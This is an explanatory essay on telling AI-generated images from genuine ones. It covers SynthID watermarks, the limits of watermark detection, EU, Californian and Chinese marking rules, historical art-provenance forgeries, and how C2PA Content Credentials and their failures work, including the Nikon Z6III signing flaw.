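A watermark placed in the starting noise requires no change to the image after generation, but the pattern makes that noise not quite random. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes a later version that mixes the ring pattern with ordinary noise so that the result has the same distribution as unmarked noise.

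### SynthID

Google announced its own image watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. It changes the finished image, using an encoder f and a decoder g. As Gowal and colleagues set it out, training looks for the pair that minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is a picture, τ is a random edit such as a crop, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The first term penalises the decoder for missing the mark in an edited picture, and the second penalises it for finding a mark that isn't there. The condition limits the visible difference d between the original and marked versions to a small amount ε.

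The same picture x appears in both terms, once with the mark and once without. The decoder therefore can't succeed by learning what synthetic pictures look like, because its marked and unmarked examples have the same content. Gowal and colleagues chose this design so that the scheme would work with future generators. They admit that it is less than ideal for any particular generator, and adjust the threshold after training to compensate.

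Gowal and colleagues had considered adding Google's watermark during generation. Some schemes that do this don't lower the quality of individual pictures, but they can make a generator's output less varied, which is very hard to test for. Such schemes also tie the watermark to one model, so Google would have needed a different detector for each generator or version. Detection can also require running a diffusion model backwards, which is slow, and Gowal and colleagues expect websites to check pictures far more often than anybody generates them.

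Marking the finished image slightly lowers its quality, and Google's developers worked to keep the loss invisible. They compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to guess which was which, aiming for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to chance. Outside raters saw only one version of each picture and looked for flaws. The developers called the mark invisible if the raters found flaws equally often in marked and unmarked images, within statistical error. Logos, pixel art, smooth gradients and black-and-white photographs were the hardest to mark invisibly, since they have little texture to hide a signal in.

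A more visible watermark would survive more editing and could hold a longer message, so developers have to balance these benefits against keeping the mark hard to see. SynthID treats detecting the mark and reading its message as separate problems. One decoder checks for the mark, while the message can identify which generator or version made the picture.

The paper's comparison with rival watermarks uses SynthID-O, a version for outside partners. Gowal and colleagues set every scheme to a false positive rate of 0.1% and report that theirs had the best image quality and missed the fewest marks after editing. They kept one threshold for all kinds of editing, which is stricter than choosing a new one for each, and fairer because in real use the edits to a picture are unknown. But a rate of 0.1% would produce a million false flags in a billion unmarked pictures, so that rate suits a comparison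 better than a public service.

### What a missing watermark tells you

Failure to detect a watermark is usually very weak evidence that a picture is genuine. The picture may be genuine, but it's also possible that its generator doesn't add a mark, that the detector looks for a different one, or that the mark has been lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's checker gives no verdict when it finds nothing.

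Suppose that 20% of the pictures reaching a newspaper are synthetic, and that 60% of those contain a watermark its detector can find. Out of 1,000 pictures, the detector flags 120. Of the 880 that remain, 80 are synthetic, so a clean result lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic from 20% to about 9%, which is useful but not enough to publish on. People who intend to deceive are also the most likely to choose a generator that adds no watermark, so the 60% would probably be much lower among deliberate fakes.

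Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and if the watermark is a separate step in the software, they can easily leave it out. *The Stable Signature* makes that harder by building the mark into the decoder, although someone who has the weights can still change them.

Ordinary handling also damages watermarks. People crop, compress, mirror, rotate and screenshot pictures, or print and scan them. Developers can train for any edit they think of, but Gowal and colleagues found that the developers of well-known schemes had overlooked common ones. One scheme didn't cover flips or rotations, and others left out several kinds of noise. Watermark designers can at least prepare for compression, which isn't possible with a generator's artifacts because nobody chooses where they appear.

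### What a watermark proves

A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, but it doesn't show that AI generated the whole file. Google's detector covers files that people created *or edited* with AI, and OpenAI describes its checker as looking for signs that its tools "processed" a file. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, therefore goes slightly too far in writing that a SynthID mark almost guarantees that AI generated the file. If a photographer asks a chatbot to remove a lamp post from a genuine news picture, the edited picture may carry a watermark, and a careless reader of the result would call the whole scene fake.

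Somebody could also put a watermark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues treat such forgery as one of the main threats to a watermark, along with theft of the model that adds it. A politician caught on camera would benefit more from a false mark than from saying that the footage looks artificial, since people have good reason to trust a positive result. The calculation with 48 bits doesn't apply to forgery, because it covers only marks detected by chance.

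### Public and restricted detectors

The detection dilemma applies to watermarks too, since a public detector also tells an attacker whether an altered picture still passes.

Google used to restrict its standalone detector to selected testers. On October 7, 2026, it opened the service to everyone, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, Google still forbids bulk queries, and it deletes uploads after giving a result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours.

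Limiting the number of queries is a sensible compromise, because someone checking one doubtful picture needs only one answer and an attacker may need a great many. The limit hinders researchers and small websites with thousands of pictures to check, so they need a separate arrangement.

### The impossibility result

Determined people can often remove a watermark. Given certain assumptions, it is possible to prove mathematically whether better design could stop them altogether.

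*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without significantly reducing the quality of the output. The paper proves that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good. The second is that the attacker can make changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the output good and that, when repeated, lead to a wide range of other good outputs. The proof doesn't depend on how a particular watermark works, so it also applies to watermarks that are better hidden.

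Zhang, Edelman and colleagues also expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models become more capable. Although better generators don't erase watermarks, they may give attackers better tools.

Gowal and colleagues, who designed Google's watermark, don't dispute that perfect security is out of reach. They argue, in effect, that it is the wrong goal, and they try to make the important attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. They found it sufficient to defend against attackers who know little about the system and have limited computing power. That seems reasonable for most of what people share online, since hardly anyone who posts an amusing synthetic picture will try to remove its watermark. It is much less reassuring for a forged video meant to swing an election.

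The assumption about judging quality seems reasonable, because an attacker only needs a picture that is good enough to use. Gowal and colleagues found automatic measures of quality unreliable and had to depend on human raters, but they were trying to make changes that nobody could see, which is far harder to judge.

### Which providers mark their output

By late 2026, several large companies were using the same watermark, SynthID. Google applies it to all the images its AI products make. OpenAI had relied on signed metadata for its images since 2024, and on May 19, 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI extended the watermark to supported audio on July 31, and on October 5 it announced it was expanding its provenance work to text in the European Union.

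When companies share a watermarking scheme, one company's detector can read another's marks. Google's public detector finds SynthID marks in pictures, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, and Simons reports that support for Apple is on the way. OpenAI's checker accepts any file but recognises only signals from OpenAI's own tools. Someone who uploads a picture from Google's generator to OpenAI's checker would get no match, and might mistake the picture for a photograph.

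More companies have promised to mark their output. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the marking part of its code of practice, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. But signing doesn't show how many of a company's pictures have a mark that anyone can read.

### The European Union's marking rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, and to make sure they can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide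 annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

The Act doesn't specify how companies must mark a picture. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, generally requires signatories to put both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video, because neither meets all four requirements alone. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. According to the code, watermarks in text may be less reliable, and companies may restrict the detectors for them to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.

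Signatories must provide a free detector, and must open it to the public if the public may see the content. By February 2, 2027, they must also make their detectors work together. They can pass queries to one another's detectors, add a public signpost that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use some comparable means. If this works, a picture would no longer get a clean result just because somebody uploaded it to the wrong company's detector.

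A watermark also becomes useless, however realistic the media is, once nobody has the detector for it. The code therefore requires a company that replaces its detector to make sure the new one can still read the old marks. A company that stops offering detection altogether, for instance because it goes out of business, must hand its detector to the authorities.

The drafters wrote that artifact detection methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements, and made them an optional extra for content that has lost its marks.

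The weakest provisions concern open-weight models and testing. A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence only has to warn users, in the documentation, against tampering with the metadata. Until there are recognised benchmarks, companies test their watermarks against their own. Bringing in independent experts is optional, but the authorities can ask for the results and for access to the detector. Outsiders will find it hard to compare two companies' error rates if each has chosen its own pictures, edits and threshold.

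### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, set its starting date as August 2, 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure of the company, the system and the time of creation in synthetic images, video and audio, and must offer a free tool that detects it. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't have to be a watermark. From January 1, 2027, websites that host models for download must not knowingly offer a generator that leaves the disclosure out. This goes further than the EU code does on open-weight models, though it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

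China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of synthetic content and hidden labels in file metadata, but only encourage watermarks. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label. If they don't find one but detect other traces of generation, they must tell users that the item may be synthetic. Metadata is easy to lose, so Chinese platforms still need artifact detection for files that arrive without a label.

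## Provenance: signed records and forged histories

Artifacts and watermarks are in the picture itself, whereas evidence of its provenance may be in a library or an archive. Painting a better forgery or improving a generator doesn't change a record that somebody else keeps. But people can forge records too, and in art they began doing so once a convincing picture was no longer enough.

In the 1960s, the dealers who sold Elmyr de Hory's fakes of modern French masters reportedly bought old art books with pasted-in colour plates and replaced a plate with a photograph of one of his pictures. A buyer who looked up the picture would then find it in a book published decades earlier.

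John Drewe, an English fraudster, planted false evidence in public archives to make fake paintings look genuine. In 1986, according to The Art Newspaper, he answered an advertisement from the painter John Myatt, who offered "genuine fakes" for £150. Drewe then commissioned more than 200 pictures in the style of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and others. Houghton points out in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* that many forgers had relied on artistic skill, whereas Drewe set out to supply the documents. He slipped photographs of the fakes into the Tate's records of two galleries, and gave the Tate £20,000.

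Drewe replaced old exhibition catalogues at the National Art Library, part of the V&A museum in London, with forged ones that listed Myatt's paintings. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) describes how he rusted the staples and stained the pages. One swap failed because the library owned a second copy of the catalogue. The genuine copy listed one Giacometti and had no pictures, while Drewe's listed three and illustrated one of the fakes. Before the trial, The Independent quoted a source as saying that the forged paintings had "an extremely strong provenance". Drewe and Myatt went to prison in 1999, but only about 70 of the paintings had been found by 2016.

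Wolfgang Beltracchi forged his pictures' histories as carefully as he checked his pigments for anachronisms. According to The Art Collector, his wife Helene said that Werner Jägers had bought many of the pictures cheaply from the dealer Alfred Flechtheim, just before Flechtheim fled Germany in 1933. To support the story, Beltracchi photographed Helene dressed as her grandmother, Josefine Jägers, with several of the pictures behind her. He left the photograph slightly out of focus and printed it on pre-war paper. The forgers also put fake Flechtheim labels on the backs of paintings. According to The Art Newspaper, Christie's sold a fake Derain for £2 million in 2007, and its catalogue reproduced one of these labels and cited another invented collection, "Knops".

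These records were false, even though the catalogue was on the library's shelf and the photograph did show a woman in front of some paintings. A digital signature can show who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, so Drewe could not have passed off his catalogue if readers had expected the gallery's signature on it. But a signature can't show that the record was true when the signer made it, and the Beltracchis could have signed their photograph.

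### How Content Credentials work

*Content Credentials* are signed provenance records for digital files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded, develops the standard. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), dated January 5, describes how a camera or program creates a record and how other software checks it.

The camera first computes a *hash* of the file, a short number that depends on every byte. A common method, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing a single bit gives a completely different result. "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in standard computer text, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. The record usually sits inside the file, so the camera leaves the record out of the hash.

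The camera then writes a set of statements, called *assertions*. One contains the hash of the picture. Others may give the camera model, time and place, or include a thumbnail. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard record must also state whether the file is newly created or an existing one opened for editing.

Next the camera hashes each assertion, lists the results in a *claim*, and signs the claim with a private key:

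claim = [SHA-256(assertion 1), SHA-256(assertion 2), …]

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make it. If a forger changes the location in an assertion, the assertion's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the claim. If the forger then replaces the hash in the claim, the signature no longer matches the claim.

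The record also includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular signer. The checking program, or *validator*, follows the chain of certificates to see whether it leads to an authority on a *trust list*. C2PA keeps one such list, and users can add others. A record is *valid* if the signature matches and the certificate was in force, and *trusted* if the chain also leads to a listed authority. A valid record can still name a false signer, because anyone can set up an authority and issue a certificate in a newspaper's name.

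The signature protects every assertion from tampering, but the signer doesn't vouch for all of them. The specification separates *created* assertions, which are the signer's own, from *gathered* ones, which come from elsewhere. A caption typed in by a photographer belongs with the gathered assertions, but a careless reader could easily assume that the camera's maker had confirmed it.

### From the camera to the newspaper

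Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood. The camera hashes the picture, adds the time and place, signs this record and stores it in the file.

At the newspaper, a picture editor opens the file and crops out a van at the edge. The editing program checks the camera's record first. The cropped picture has different bytes, so the program computes a new hash and signs a second record, which lists the original photograph as an *ingredient* and the crop as an action. It also keeps the camera's record in the file. When the newspaper publishes the picture, its system adds a third record.

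A reader's validator compares the newest record with the published picture. It can also check the camera's signature, but it can't check the camera's hash without the uncropped photograph, which the reader doesn't have. For that, the reader has to rely on the editing program's note that everything matched when the editor opened the file. If the camera's record includes a thumbnail, the reader can see roughly what the crop removed.

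If the editor had cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials and then opened it in one that does, the history would be missing the crop. According to C2PA's explainer, whoever signed the next record would implicitly vouch for the crop.

Now suppose somebody downloads the published picture and changes one pixel. The new hash doesn't match the one in the newspaper's record, so the validator reports that the picture has changed since the newspaper signed it. The chance of a match by luck is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. But the hash doesn't show how much has changed, so the validator would give the same result if somebody had added a body to the water or a website had merely compressed the file.

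After tampering, nobody can make the newspaper's signed record valid again without the newspaper's private key. But a forger can delete the record or sign a new one under another name. The signature therefore protects readers only if they expect to see the newspaper's name and notice when it's missing.

### Recovering a lost record

Records often get lost without malice, so C2PA also allows *soft bindings*, which identify a picture by its content instead of its exact bytes. One kind is a watermark that contains an identification number. A validator reads the number and looks up a copy of the record online.

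The other kind is a *fingerprint*, which a program computes from the picture without adding anything to it. A simple version shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 squares, then writes 1 for each square that is lighter than average and 0 for the rest. A compressed copy will usually give almost the same 64 bits, so the program searches for stored fingerprints that differ in only a few places. But two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, and a small but important edit may not change any bits.

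*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, examines how far these methods can support one another. For files that start with a signed record, a watermark and a stored fingerprint, it lists 60 combinations of results that a validator might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 justify high confidence. In each of those, either the attached record is valid and its hash matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint match alone never justifies high confidence.

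These figures count possible results, not files, so they don't mean that a third of pictures would pass. The second situation covers only files that have lost their record but are otherwise unchanged. If a website has also compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash can't show whether somebody altered the picture as well.

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave the weaker ones to investigators. This would prevent some serious mistakes, but it would probably also hide many correctly recovered records from people on social media, where compression is routine.

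### Support from cameras, phones and platforms

More than 6,000 C2PA members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials by early 2026, according to C2PA. In January, Young and colleagues listed Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Leica, Canon and Nikon among recent devices that support the standard. The number of organisations doesn't show how many pictures reach readers with their records intact. Young and colleagues expected most files a validator checked to have no usable record until adoption spread.

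Social media platforms are a large part of the problem. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a digital marker of its origin to eight of them. Only YouTube added a warning, hidden in the clip's description, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. All eight removed the marker. One clip can't give a reliable failure rate, but this result suggests that removal was normal.

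Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, carried out a larger audit that October. It published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reports that significant gaps remained on many platforms. A correct label is also less useful than the record itself, because a platform can read the record, add a label and then delete the record, leaving readers to trust the platform.

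There are some reasons to expect improvement. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee on July 28, 2026, according to C2PA. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible, and to let users inspect it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones for sale there will have to give users the option of adding it. Young and colleagues worry that the platform rules could lead companies to also display ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

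### The Nikon Z6III

A record can reach the reader intact and correctly signed and still be false. In 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera through a software update. Nikon says owners could request a certificate through its online service and load it onto the camera.

At the beginning of September, a Nikon Z6III owner named Adam Horshack found that he could get the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. He copied a raw file from a camera without the signing feature to the Z6III's memory card. Then he used the Z6III's multiple exposure mode to combine it with a black frame, and the camera signed the result as an authentic photograph. As heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out, he didn't have to break the cryptography.

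Nikon suspended the service on September 5, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then converted a synthetic picture of a pug flying an aeroplane to Nikon's raw format and used the same multiple exposure flaw to get it signed. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued.

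Revoking a certificate works only if validators check whether it has been revoked. Horshack showed that other validation sites still accepted the falsified pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

Revoking a certificate can also hurt honest photographers. Under C2PA's rules, a record without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the issuer revokes its certificate, so a genuine photograph would fail verification along with the pug image. A record time-stamped before the revocation can remain valid, which protects honest owners but could also protect someone who exploited the flaw before anyone noticed.

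Young and colleagues doubt that any conventional offline camera can support high confidence in its records, because the owner controls the camera. The hardware may prevent the owner from copying the private key but still let an unauthorised program use it. They recommend isolated security hardware inside cameras, and think the problem is easier to solve on current phones, which can detect some kinds of tampering. Version 2.3 of the standard lets certificates reflect how secure a device is, but as of January 2026 C2PA had given no guidance on how validators should show this to the public.

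For its 60 combinations, the study assumes signing takes place online in a secure data centre, with Microsoft as the example signer. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its researchers have little reason to exaggerate the standard's weaknesses, though a cloud company may prefer signing in the cloud.

### True records that mislead

Even a perfectly secure camera can photograph a screen. If somebody displays a synthetic image of a flood on a good monitor and photographs it, the camera can accurately record when and where it took the picture. Beltracchi's photograph of Helene worked in much the same way, since it was an unaltered picture of a staged scene.

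Young and colleagues describe a related attack in which someone removes the record and watermark from a synthetic picture, takes a screen capture, and signs it with a stolen certificate, falsely stating that a camera took it. Validators can reject such pictures once the certificate's owner reports the theft and the certificate is removed from the trust list. Someone who photographs a screen with their own camera doesn't need to steal a certificate, so there may be no theft to report.

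C2PA's specification allows a record to include a depth map, which could show that the subject was flat. But that would only help with cameras that measure depth, and the subject of a genuine photograph can also be flat, as with a poster.

As with watermarks, a trivial AI edit can make a genuine photograph look synthetic if a website discloses only that AI was used. Young and colleagues recommend showing readers where the change was made, with a thumbnail of the original, so they can judge whether the edit matters.

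Many misleading posts pair a real, unedited picture with a false caption. This was one of the three kinds of misleading post that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X. A signed date and place could expose a caption that presents an old flood as today's. But the caption is usually in the post, outside the file, so the signature doesn't cover it. A reader would have to open the record and compare it with the caption, which is impossible if the platform has removed the record.

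### Risks to photographers

A record of when and where a photo was taken can expose a false caption, but it can also put the photographer in danger. C2PA's example of a camera record includes the GPS location. Its explainer describes a hypothetical case in which someone films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human rights organisation, which removes the details that could identify the person who filmed it.

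The standard allows for this through *redaction*. An editing program deletes an assertion from the old record, and the new record declares the deletion. The old claim still contains the hash of the deleted assertion, so somebody could try to recover a location by hashing every likely place until one matched. A program can make this infeasible by including 16 or 32 random bytes in the assertion when it first computes the hash.

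Deleting the location may not be enough to hide who took a picture. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, anyone who learns who took one can link the rest to that person. Microsoft has released an open-source prototype of techniques that hide the signer's identity while keeping the picture verifiable. These techniques may make a case like Nikon's harder to handle, because a company that can't tell its signers apart will struggle to revoke only the dishonest signer's certificate.

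### How long a signature lasts

Better generators don't make signatures easier to forge. Even if a synthetic picture is statistically identical to a photograph, its maker can't sign it as a newspaper without that newspaper's private key. Signatures do become less reliable over time, but for reasons other than improvements in generators.

A signed record without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires, even if nobody has touched the file. To prevent this, the signing program can send a hash of the signature to a *time-stamping authority*, which returns a signed statement of the time. A validator can then confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was still in force. C2PA (2025) keeps a separate trust list for these authorities.

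A trusted time-stamp would have been useless to the Beltracchis, because their photograph had to look decades older than it was. But a camera in a flooded town may have no connection to a time-stamping authority. It can record the time from its own clock, which C2PA treats as a claim rather than proof. A time-stamp obtained a week later shows only that the record existed by then.

Under C2PA's specification, validators can go on checking time-stamped records indefinitely, but this works only as long as nobody can forge the signatures. Version 2.3 permits three families of signature algorithm (ECDSA, RSA and Ed25519), which rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem called the discrete logarithm. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Its owner could use the public key in a newspaper's certificate to calculate the matching private key, then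 sign anything in the newspaper's name. If the time-stamping authority used one of the same algorithms, the attacker could backdate the record too. The same computer would be much less of a threat to SHA-256 hashes.

According to its explainer, C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, once stable support for it is widely available in common cryptographic software. The US standards agency NIST specifies ML-DSA in FIPS 204. The change would protect new records but not existing ones. An archive could preserve the value of its old records by getting quantum-resistant time-stamps for them before anybody could forge the original signatures.

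### What a missing record shows

In C2PA's explainer, the answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe". Adding a record is optional. A picture without one may be fake, but it may also lack a record because the camera was old, the photographer was afraid to add one, or a platform removed it.

A missing record is stronger evidence that a picture is synthetic when more genuine photographs have one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic, and none of those has a trusted record from a camera. If 10% of the 800 genuine photographs have a record, 920 pictures lack one, and about 22% of these are synthetic, barely more than the 20% in the whole set. If 90% of the genuine photographs have a record, only 280 pictures lack one, and about 71% of these are synthetic.

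Wider adoption would therefore make a missing record more suspicious, which would be unfair to people who can't add one. Young and colleagues expect readers to become more sceptical of unsigned media as records spread, and they point to people who film human rights abuses without access to formal provenance tools. Even in the second example, 80 of the 280 pictures without a record are genuine.

A missing record is more informative when there was good reason to expect one. If a picture has no signed record but is credited to a news agency that signs everything it publishes, the reader should look for the agency's own copy, because a platform may have removed the record from this one. The V&A's second catalogue exposed Drewe because he didn't know it existed.
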